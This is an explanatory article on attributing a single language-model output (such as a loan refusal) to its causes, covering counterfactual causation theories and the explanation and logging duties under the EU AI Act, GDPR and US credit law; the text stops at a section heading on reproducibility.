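# Explaining what caused a single AI output: attribution methods and legal traceability

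## What it means to say what caused one output

Causal attribution in artificial intelligence means trying to establish what made a system produce one output, such as a single refusal or diagnosis. It differs from the more familiar work of describing how a model behaves on average. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, makes the same distinction between type causality ("smoking causes lung cancer") and actual causality (David's thirty years of smoking caused the cancer he got last year). Most of the demand for attribution comes from law, since rules on automated decisions, product liability and copyright can oblige a company to account for one case. The methods come from machine-learning researchers, who mostly developed them without that demand in mind.

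Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a language model. Its software passes the model one applicant's file: a monthly income of €2,400, two missed payments in the past year, four months with the current employer, and a postcode. The software also retrieves the bank's lending policy, under which staff must refuse anyone with arrears in the past twelve months or less than six months in their job. The model outputs "refuse", and the applicant asks why.

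### How the answer comes about

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, typically billions of numbers. Developers start these numbers at random values, then adjust them in many small steps so that the function assigns higher probability to the text in a training collection. Later training on preferred answers or scored attempts adjusts them further. The training data and the random seeds (the numbers that set the starting values and the order of the examples) therefore determine the parameters, which stay the same until the developer releases a new version.

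When a request arrives, the software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt and the parameters the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one. In effect the sampler lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, picks a random number and takes the token on which it lands. The software appends that token to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. With D for the training data, s for the seeds, x for the prompt and u for the random numbers in the sampler:

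parameters θ = Train(D, s)

output = Sample(p(· | x, θ), u)

If "refuse" has a probability of 0.9, about one run in ten on the same file will end in "approve".

We can look for a cause of the refusal in four places. The first is the input, such as the line about missed payments. The second is the internal computation, in which certain components of the network passed on information from that line and used it to produce a high probability for "refuse". The third is the training data, because the parameters would have been different without some of its examples. The fourth is the pipeline around the model, which includes the retrieval step that fetched the policy, the prompt template, the sampler's settings and, if the system is an agent, any earlier model calls and tool calls.

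An output can have causes in several of these places at once. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a drunk eighteen-year-old who dies in a single-car crash. Many people would blame the drink, a road engineer the sharp curve, a politician the legal drinking age and a psychologist a recent break-up. All of them can be right, because each treats a different feature of the situation as open to change and the rest as background. Similarly, the bank's model might have approved the loan if either the arrears line or an out-of-date policy document had been absent. Percentages therefore can't be added across places. An attribution that gives the arrears line 70% of the credit among the inputs does not leave 30% for the training data, because the calculation took the model's parameters as given.

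### Records, explanations and attributions

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. In one scenario, similar to the loan case, a customer follows a bank assistant's mortgage advice and underwriters later judge the product unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live, which prompt template and sampling settings were active, and who approved the release. Many organisations have this information scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. But even a complete and well-organised record would not show whether the missed payments or the postcode had affected the answer in the loan case.

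An explanation can be useful to a person without describing what happened in the model. "We declined because of two missed payments" is short, and the applicant can dispute it or act on it. If the bank asks the model to justify the refusal, the model will produce a fluent paragraph that cites the policy, whatever caused the refusal. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes such self-explanations as "plausible by default", a result of how developers train the models, and warns that it is dangerous for a doctor to accept one without checking it.

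A causal attribution is a claim about what the output would have been if someone had intervened to change one thing. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) uses a strict version of this idea, in which one variable changes while the case and the random noise stay the same. The claim is definite only if it specifies what changes, the value it changes to, and what stays fixed.

Whether something counts as a cause can depend on which replacement values are considered. Halpern discusses a pollution case in which 14 units of effluent are enough to cause injury, and one defendant discharged 15 units and another 13. If the first defendant could only have discharged 15 units or none, the second defendant's 13 made no difference either way. If the first could have discharged 4, the second's 13 would have brought the total above 14, so they count as a cause on Halpern and Pearl's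 definition. A loan file raises the same problem, since an analyst can replace an income of €2,400 with zero, the average applicant's income or a blank, and may get three different attributions.

The choice of what to hold fixed matters as much. Mahale simulated a four-step agent in which a retrieval supplied the decisive information and a later tool call acted on it. Attributing the outcome to the step where it became inevitable identified the tool call in all 60 runs. Measuring each step's effect with the later randomness held fixed identified the retrieval in 52. Mahale regards both answers as defensible and concludes that a company filing an attribution must state which question it answered.

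Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well an attribution predicts what changes when someone changes the named cause. Plausibility is how convincing the attribution looks to a reader. If an attribution credits the missed payments and gives the postcode no weight, an auditor can test its fidelity by swapping the postcode, then deleting the missed payments, and comparing the resulting answers with the prediction. Researchers often define faithfulness more broadly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, whose results can vary between tasks and models. The thesis treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large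 Language Models* (2025) notes that work on hallucination often uses the word to mean that the output sticks to the user's input. A supplier that calls its system "faithful" may therefore not be making a claim about causes.

### The but-for test

Under the but-for test in law, which is also counterfactual, conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of "cause in fact" in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. Attribution methods bear only on cause in fact. Courts separately require "proximate cause", which means roughly that the cause is close enough to the harm to justify liability.

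Leaving aside the randomness of sampling for now, we can apply the but-for test to the loan file. If we delete the missed payments, the model still answers "refuse" because four months in the job is too short. If we restore them and change the four months to five years, the model still refuses, this time because of the arrears. Neither fact is therefore a but-for cause, yet changing both changes the answer to "approve". An attribution method that removes one item at a time will give both facts a score of zero. An auditor who also removes one item at a time will find that the method has perfect fidelity, and will detect the error only by removing both facts together.

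Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, distinguish two forms of it. In duplicative causation, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. In preemptive causation, one fire destroys the house before the other arrives. They insist that such cases are not rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when two culpable people each do enough to cause a harm, both are universally held liable, while in preemption cases liability falls only on the preempting cause.

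One attempt to fix the but-for test makes matters worse by describing the harm in more detail, as "destruction by two fires", so that each fire becomes necessary to it. Wright and Puppe object that this assumes the answer, and that the same method would make the victim's hat a cause of the injury if the description mentioned the hat. The same problem arises with language models, because small edits to a prompt often change the wording of the answer. If the outcome under test is the exact text of the refusal letter, nearly everything in the file may count as a cause, so the test should use the decision as the outcome instead.

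Another patch is a German rule, the "formula of alternatives", which counts each of several conditions as a cause if removing any one of them leaves the result intact but removing them all changes it. The rule counts both the arrears and the short employment as causes, as desired. But it can also count the postcode, which played no part in the refusal, because removing the postcode alone changes nothing while removing it together with the other two changes the answer. Wright and Puppe make this objection in general form. In a lending case, the error could produce a false finding of discrimination, because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity.

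### Necessary elements and actual causes

Richard Wright's own solution is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition was a cause if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without it. The missed payments and the policy's arrears clause are together sufficient for refusal, but the clause alone is not. The same holds for the four months' employment and its clause. Both facts are therefore causes, but the postcode is not, because no sufficient set depends on it.

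The test's weak point is the word "sufficient". Halpern illustrates the problem with a story that Wright also discusses. Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. The combination of poisoning the tea and drinking it still looks sufficient for death, which would make Claire's poison a cause. Wright replies that the set of conditions must include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern sees no reason in the test itself to add that condition, and no point at which such additions would stop. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) formally defines facts as sufficient for a result if the equation governing the result produces it whatever values the other variables take. An analyst can at least approximate that check for a language model, though not for a burnt house, by keeping the arrears line and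 its clause, varying the rest of the file many times, and seeing whether the refusals persist.

Halpern and Judea Pearl, also a computer scientist, define causes using equations. Write A for arrears, E for short employment and R for refusal, each 1 if present and 0 if not. The policy then gives R = max(A, E), and in the applicant's case A = E = 1. In their approach, a fact is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred, if the outcome would have changed with the fact under some permitted "contingency" for the other variables, and if the cause contains nothing superfluous. Versions of the definition differ over which contingencies they permit. In the earlier versions, an analyst may, within certain restrictions, suppose that the employment was long. The refusal then depends on the arrears, so the arrears are a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the short employment.

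Halpern's 2015 modification permits the analyst only to freeze other variables at the values they actually had. In symbols, X = x is a cause of φ in model M and context u if, for some other variables W with actual values w,

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

that is, φ fails once X takes some other value x′ while W stays as it was. Freezing E at 1 does not help the arrears, so here the cause is the pair, and each fact is "part of a cause". Halpern counts it in the definition's favour that it separates this case from one in which refusal requires both facts, where each would be a cause by itself. A related measure gives a number. Halpern reports a proposal, made with Hana Chockler, that sets a cause's degree of responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. The arrears and the employment each score 1/2, and each voter in an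 11–0 election scores 1/6. Shapley values, a common tool for input attribution, divide credit by a different rule.

Suppose the system checks arrears first and stops as soon as it finds any, so it never runs the employment check on this file. An analyst can add a variable for "refused at the employment check", whose actual value is 0, and hold it at 0. Removing the arrears then removes the refusal, so the arrears are the cause and the short employment is not even part of a cause. Yet this system gives the same answer to every file as the one that weighs both facts together. To tell the two systems apart, an analyst needs evidence from inside the model or from the pipeline's records, because experiments on the inputs alone give the same results for both.

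All these verdicts depend on the choice of variables, so two expert witnesses can apply the same definition correctly and disagree. Halpern regards this dependence as a virtue because it moves the dispute to which model describes the world better. The choice between definitions may matter less than the choice of variables. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) starts from twelve ways of formalising the NESS idea and reduces them to six distinct definitions, one of which is Halpern's modified definition.

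### When the output is partly chance

When outputs are sampled at random, whether a cause was necessary for one of them is a matter of probability. Pearl's probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, write it as PN = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y), where x and y are the cause and the outcome, and y′ₓ′ means that the outcome would have been absent had the cause been absent. Frequencies alone do not generally determine PN, but they can limit its range. If nothing confounds the comparison, PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR (the relative risk) is the outcome's frequency with the cause divided by its frequency without. Courts have often treated a relative risk above 2 as enough for legal responsibility. This fits the "more probable than not" standard because, by this formula,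 PN must then exceed one half. A lower relative risk does not prove that PN is one half or less, because the formula gives only a minimum.

A second hypothetical applicant has missed payments but a long employment record, and the model refuses the application in 90% of runs. When the analyst deletes the missed payments, the model refuses it in 30%. There is no confounding, because the analyst made the change herself. The risk ratio is 3, and Tian and Pearl's bounds put the probability of necessity between 0.67 and 0.78. If the first applicant's refusal rate is 90% with or without the missed payments, the bounds are 0 and 0.11. The probability of necessity can be used when outputs vary by chance, but it is still a but-for test and fails, as all such tests do, when the outcome is overdetermined.

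*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows these bounds by using partial knowledge of the causal structure. With a language model, part of the missing knowledge is how the sampler turns a random number into a token. The second applicant's answer can be treated as one draw between two tokens, in which the sampler gives each token a range of numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose range contains the random number. If "refuse" always comes first, its range is 0 to 0.9 with the arrears and 0 to 0.3 without them, so two thirds of the refusals would become approvals and PN is 0.67. Some samplers put the most probable token first. The range for "refuse" is then 0 to 0.9 with the arrears and 0.7 to 1 without them, so PN is 0.78. Mahale found that agreement between paired runs collapses under a sampler that sorts this way. If the random number in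 the applicant's own run was 0.2, then without the missed payments the answer would still have been a refusal under the first sampler but an approval under the second.

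## What the law requires for a single decision

The bank's duties to the refused applicant depend on which country's law applies and how much of the decision the bank left to the model. In the European Union, the two main laws are the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems much as older laws regulate products, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and protects people whose data companies process. US federal law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and some states have added rules on automated decisions. Some of these duties concern the system in general, and a company can meet them in full and still have nothing to tell the applicant. Others concern a single decision or output.

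### Roles and dates under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties depend on whether a system is "high-risk". This category covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I), and systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education and assessing creditworthiness. The bank's loan-screening software is therefore high-risk.

Under the law, the bank may be a provider, a deployer or both. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. If the bank buys a finished screening product, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds its own software around a general-purpose language model, it is both, and it will need information from the model's supplier. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing what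 information and technical access the supplier will give.

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force a few days earlier and postponed them. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules on classification, logging and documentation, now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. In its recitals, the European Union blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave the European Union more time.

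The Omnibus also rewrote Article 111(2), which covers systems already in use. For a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the new dates, the Act applies to operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that introduces its screening software in mid-2027 and never significantly changes the design may therefore never have the duties described below.

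### Logs and documentation

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 12(2) requires "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's intended purpose, but the Act never defines traceability. The logs are meant for identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in operation. Mahale found that none of the provisions behind these purposes requires a record of what individual components did. A provider could log enough to serve all these purposes and still be unable to tell whether the arrears line or a retrieved document determined a contested refusal.

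Article 12(3) sets minimum log content only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even these records would not explain why the system matched one face to another. The Act sets no minimum log content for credit scoring systems.

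The provider must also write technical documentation for the authorities, and Annex IV lists its contents. Three items come closest to explaining outputs:

- Point 2(b) covers the system's design specifications, including its general logic, the main design choices and the relevance of the different parameters.
- Point 2(c) covers the architecture, including "how software components build on or feed into each other".
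- Point 2(e) covers human oversight, including an assessment of the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret the outputs.

The provider writes all of this before the system goes on the market. As Mahale notes, the provider therefore supplies a general diagram of the pipeline under point 2(c), but no account of how the components behaved on one occasion. An official could read the whole file without learning whether the postcode affected the decision about this applicant.

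Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and, "where relevant", the mechanisms for collecting and interpreting its logs. Because of these qualifications, a provider whose product has no explanation feature can argue that it has nothing to describe.

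The provider must keep the system's documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market (Article 18), but providers and deployers must keep logs for at least six months, and only the logs under their control (Articles 19 and 26(6)). Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial-services law already requires, which, as Mahale points out, were not designed for causal attribution. If the pipeline uses several outside services, no company has to hold the complete record. An applicant who complains after eight months may find that the logs of her case have been deleted, even though the provider must still keep the system's documentation.

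Article 21(2) lets authorities demand access to the logs, though the Omnibus postponed this power along with the logging duty. But the Act lets providers decide what most logs contain, so investigators with access may not find what they need. The next section covers the technical question of what a sufficient log would contain.

### The draft logging standard

Companies that follow a harmonised European standard can be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Such a standard could specify what logs must contain, which Article 12 leaves open. Mahale found that the European Commission's formal request for one does not specify this either. The request only requires the standards bodies to cover all the elements of Article 12.

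CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies doing this work, have nevertheless produced a draft, prEN 18229-1. Mahale treated its contents as unknown, but a published sample of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) defines traceability for the purposes of Article 12 as being able to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if it lets an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The bank could pass this test by showing that the approved version of the model was running and that staff used it only for loan applications. The definition does not mention the affected person or require anyone to establish why the output was a refusal.

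The draft also goes further than Article 12 in other ways. It requires the provider to choose a level of traceability based on the hazardous situations it has identified. If the associated harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until it is possible to identify and attribute the harm, which could take much longer than six months. A note to the definition of "event" adds that logged events can help in analysing causal chains. The draft also refers to a companion international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which may provide further detail. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the companion had reached its final draft but that neither document was finished.

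The European draft went out for public comment, known as the enquiry stage, on 28 May 2026, and Mahale gives 20 August as the closing date. Publication is forecast for 30 May 2027. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards can skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry is positive. Comments then go into the next version, so the first published version might stay close to the draft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed it and had its reference published in the EU's Official Journal. On the current forecast, the standard will be published about six months before the logging duty starts.

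### Investigating a serious incident

Article 73(6) comes closest to requiring a causal investigation. After reporting a serious incident, a provider must carry out "the necessary investigations" into the incident and the system, including a risk assessment and corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes". Serious incidents include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory pattern of loan refusals could qualify. A provider that discovered such a pattern could not simply retrain the model and then investigate the new version.

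The provider owes this duty to the authorities, and Article 73 gives the applicant no right to see the results. Reports normally go to a national market surveillance authority. Under the Omnibus, they go to the Commission's AI Office if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with exceptions that include some systems supplied by financial institutions. The AI Office can also order companies to explain the systems it supervises and to retain data and documents. These powers may produce more evidence about a single output than the logging rules do, but only if the Office chooses to use them.

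Mahale observes that Article 73(6) does not specify which records the provider should base its investigation on. A provider with poor logs must still investigate, but it may have to reconstruct the event from whatever its engineers happened to keep.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives the applicant her own right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded. The applicant makes her request to the bank, as the deployer, even if a vendor built the system and understands it better.

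The bank then owes her a clear and "meaningful" explanation of what part the AI system played in reaching the decision, and of the decision's "main elements". If a loan officer looked at the model's refusal and confirmed it, the bank could explain the system's role by saying that the software recommended refusal and an officer made the final decision. It could explain the main elements by naming the missed payments and the short employment.

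On Mahale's reading this would be enough, because neither part covers how the software produced its output. If the model had responded to the postcode, and the officer had then found the arrears and relied on them, the bank's explanation would describe the officer's decision accurately but leave out what caused the recommendation.

BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, wants a broader reading. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation must let people recognise a breach of their rights and decide whether to complain, so it should cover the specific data the system used and how the system reached the outcome. BEUC also cites the Court of Justice's interpretation of the GDPR's right to an explanation, discussed below, and argues that it carries over to the AI Act. The argument from purpose has some force, since an applicant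 cannot challenge the influence of her postcode if nobody tells her about it. The argument from wording is weaker because, although both laws use the word "meaningful", the GDPR attaches it to information about "the logic involved", and Article 86 contains no such phrase.

The text gives little help in choosing between these readings. In *Enlightenment 4.0*, a 2025 report for Austria's social affairs ministry, Hospes, Müller and colleagues noted that Article 86 has no detailed instructions on what companies must disclose and that there was no case law. BEUC has asked for official guidelines.

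A Bulgarian court hearing a dispute over automatically generated mobile-phone bills has asked the Court of Justice whether Article 86 lets a judge demand the source code and the algorithm from the trader (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). The case is poorly suited to settling the question, because phone billing is not one of the uses in Annex III. In May, Smith (2026) concluded in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither this case nor a second one, C-245/25, could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86.

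### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

Mahale argues that the Omnibus created a sixteen-month gap in which people can demand explanations that the Act does not require any company to be able to substantiate. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. The logs and documentation that could support an explanation are not compulsory until December 2027.

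The dates are correct, but the right may still not be usable. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is Article 6(2), which is in Chapter III, Section 1. The Omnibus postponed that section too. A bank could therefore argue that no Annex III system will legally be high-risk until 2 December 2027, and that Article 86 applies to no system before then.

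The applicant can reasonably reply that Annex III already exists and names creditworthiness, and that the legislature chose which sections to postpone and did not include Article 86. If Article 86 had no effect yet, its start date would be pointless. However, the Omnibus also postponed the exemption in Article 6(3) for some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as tools for narrow procedural tasks. If Annex III alone determined whether Article 86 applies, the article would, awkwardly, cover minor tools for sixteen months and then stop covering them.

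Article 111(2) is a greater obstacle. It exempts operators, including deployers, from everything in the Act except its outright prohibitions if their high-risk systems were in service before the new dates, unless the design later changes significantly. Any system that refuses a loan in 2026 is in service before December 2027. If that system is not yet high-risk, Article 86 does not cover it, and if it is high-risk, Article 111(2) exempts the bank.

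A court might avoid this result by deciding that Article 111(2) was meant to spare companies from redesigning existing products and does not affect individuals' rights. But it would then have to read "this Regulation shall apply" as referring to only part of the Regulation. Under the Regulation's present wording, Article 86 is unlikely to help a refused applicant before December 2027, and it may not help her after that if the bank keeps its old system. The same objections apply to the duty to investigate in Article 73(6), which Mahale also describes as in force.

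Article 86 will remain a fallback even once it is usable, because its third paragraph says it applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. BEUC concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR entitles someone to an explanation. On that reading, it would mainly serve people whose cases a human decided with the help of an AI system.

### The GDPR and the procedure "actually applied"

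The GDPR is the better basis for a request about a refusal in 2026. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

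In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which concerned a German credit agency, the Court of Justice limited companies' ability to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve each output. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. The agency must then explain its output, the score. The law is less certain for a bank that runs its own model and has a loan officer confirm the answers, because the judgment concerned a score passed from one company to another.

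In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what the information must contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score indicating very good credit. The Austrian court noted that this score contradicted the assessment that had led to the refusal.

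An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed that CK receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also proposed that the agency give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

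The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result (paragraph 57). The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to obtain the specific result (paragraph 58). The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough (paragraphs 58 and 59). Citing official guidelines, the Court added that the controller should find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria and need not disclose the full algorithm (paragraph 60). The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and the controller must explain the processing even if it is complex (paragraph 61).

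Under paragraph 62, the national court could, for example, find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual of the kind that attribution methods produce. Paragraphs 63 to 65 separate CK's complaints. Her rights to check that her personal data are correct and to see the profile that the agency really used come from a different part of Article 15. But if the agency's "actual" profiling produced a different result from the one it sent her, explaining the difference is part of explaining the logic involved. Paragraph 66 repeats the test from paragraph 58 as the Court's answer.

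The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful, so even a clear description of some other procedure fails. The agency's account of equal weighting shows why this matters. The requirements that an explanation be concise and intelligible serve the reader. The Court rejected the bare formula only because it failed these requirements, since a correct formula would describe the calculation with complete fidelity.

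The statement in paragraph 62 is easy to understand, and it is also a claim about the system that an auditor can test by changing the data and running the system again. The Court recommended it as transparent and intelligible but did not say how anyone should check that it is true.

Such a statement can be true and still inadequate. In the original loan case, either fact alone was enough for refusal, so the bank could truthfully tell the applicant that changing just one would have made no difference. Only a statement about both facts would show her what had to be different for her to get the loan. If the model samples its answers, an accurate statement describes a change in the refusal rate.

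The word "procedure" raises a further difficulty. A system that weighs both facts and one that stops at the arrears apply different procedures, but a statement in the form of paragraph 62 would be the same for both. It's unclear whether the Court would want the bank to distinguish them, which the bank could not do from experiments on the input alone.

CK also has few ways to check what the agency tells her. The Court did not give her the comparison scores that the expert had proposed. It did rule that a controller who objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must hand the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see (paragraphs 74 to 76). Austria's general rule denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. In such disputes, an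 authority or a court-appointed expert will be better placed than the applicant to test the explanation's fidelity.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate package of changes to EU data law, still pending, that would amend Article 22. The Article now opens with a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The amendment would turn this opening into a list of conditions under which companies may make such decisions. It would also specify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for the bank to automate refusals. People would keep the right to contest a decision and the right to information in Article 15(1)(h), on which the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment rests.

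### United States

In the United States, lenders are subject to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A creditor that refuses an application must notify the applicant, generally within 30 days, and must either state its reasons or tell her that she can request them. The reasons must be "specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. The duty covers every refusal, whether a person or a model made it, and the reasons must explain that particular decision.

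Under the official commentary on the regulation, the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful. The bank could therefore comply with two short phrases, "delinquent payments" and "length of employment", if those were the principal reasons.

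For scoring systems that award points, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons, and they work like simple attribution methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and select the factors on which she falls furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

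The choice of comparison group can change which factor shows the largest shortfall. Suppose the applicant gets 5 points for her payment record and 10 for employment. Applicants near the pass mark average 12 and 14, so her larger shortfall is in payment record (7 points against 4). All applicants together average 16 and 25, which makes her larger shortfall employment (15 against 11). Under the commentary, a lender may use either method, or another that gives similar results. A language model does not assign points to each factor, so a lender that uses one must first find another way to measure how much each factor mattered.

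The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, addressed such models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex to understand. In 2023 it warned lenders against picking the nearest item on its sample checklist if that item does not reflect the real reason. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should confirm that a circular is still in effect before citing it. The underlying duty does not depend on the circulars, because the regulation itself requires specific reasons.

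Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, came closer to requiring a causal attribution. After an adverse decision on matters such as credit or employment, the deployer had to state the principal reasons, including the degree to which the AI system contributed and how. A deployer can't estimate that degree without some idea of what would have happened if the system's output had been different. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026, amid pressure to rewrite it, so companies should check the current statute before relying on the 2024 wording.

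California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. On request, a business must explain the technology's logic so that the consumer can understand how it processed her personal information to generate an output about her. Like the GDPR right, this one concerns the output as well as the decision. However, it may not help a loan applicant much, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information already subject to the federal financial-privacy law.

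### The duties compared

The cause of an output can also matter under product liability and copyright law, but only once a dispute has begun, so the table omits them.

| Rule | Who owes it to whom | What they owe | Object | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV | Provider to authorities | Technical documentation, kept for ten years | System | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
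| AI Act, Articles 12, 19, 21 and 26(6) | Provider to authorities; deployers must also retain logs | Automatic logging; logs kept for at least six months | System in operation | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Instructions, including any features that help explain outputs | System and its outputs | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 73(6) | Provider to authorities | Investigation of a serious incident | Incident and system | 2 August 2026 on paper; doubtful before December 2027 |
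| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | Decision | 2 August 2026 on paper; doubtful before December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to the person concerned | Procedure and principles "actually applied" | Automated decision, including a score | 25 May 2018 |
| Regulation B | Creditor to applicant | Specific principal reasons | Decision | Already in force |
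| Colorado AI law (2024 text) | Deployer to consumer | Principal reasons and the system's degree of contribution | Decision | Postponed in 2025 to 30 June 2026; check for later changes |
| California rules | Business to consumer | Logic of the technology and outcome for the consumer | Output and decision | 1 January 2027 |

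## Keeping a record from which the output can be reproduced

To find out whether the postcode affected the refusal, an analyst can run the applicant's file again with a different postcode. The comparison is useful only if the unchanged file still gives the original answer. If 100 unchanged reruns produce 95 refusals and 100 reruns with the new postcode produce 94, the difference could easily be noise. Mahale calls the variation among unchanged reruns the replay floor and doesn't allow anyone to report an effect smaller than it.

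The other families of methods need a rerun too. Servers normally discard the model's intermediate values once the answer is complete, so anyone tracing the internal computation has to run the model again and measure them. Training-data attribution starts from the parameters that produced the output, so the analyst needs that same version of the model. With an agent, the analyst replays the recorded steps up to the one she wants to change, then lets the system continue from there.

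### What to store

The bank has to keep everything that determined the answer. The first item is the exact prompt, including the template, the order of the fields and the full text of the retrieved policy. A link to the policy is not enough, because the bank may revise the document. The second item is the model. A version number helps only if someone still has that version's parameters, and a general product name may later refer to a different model.

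The record must also include the sampler's settings and the random numbers the sampler used. If the system called any tools, the bank should store their replies, since a credit bureau may give a different answer when asked again. The bank must also keep the rule that turned the model's text into a decision, such as a short program that checks for the word "refuse" in the first line. If an engineer later changes that program, the same text could produce a different decision.

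### Why temperature zero and a fixed seed are not enough

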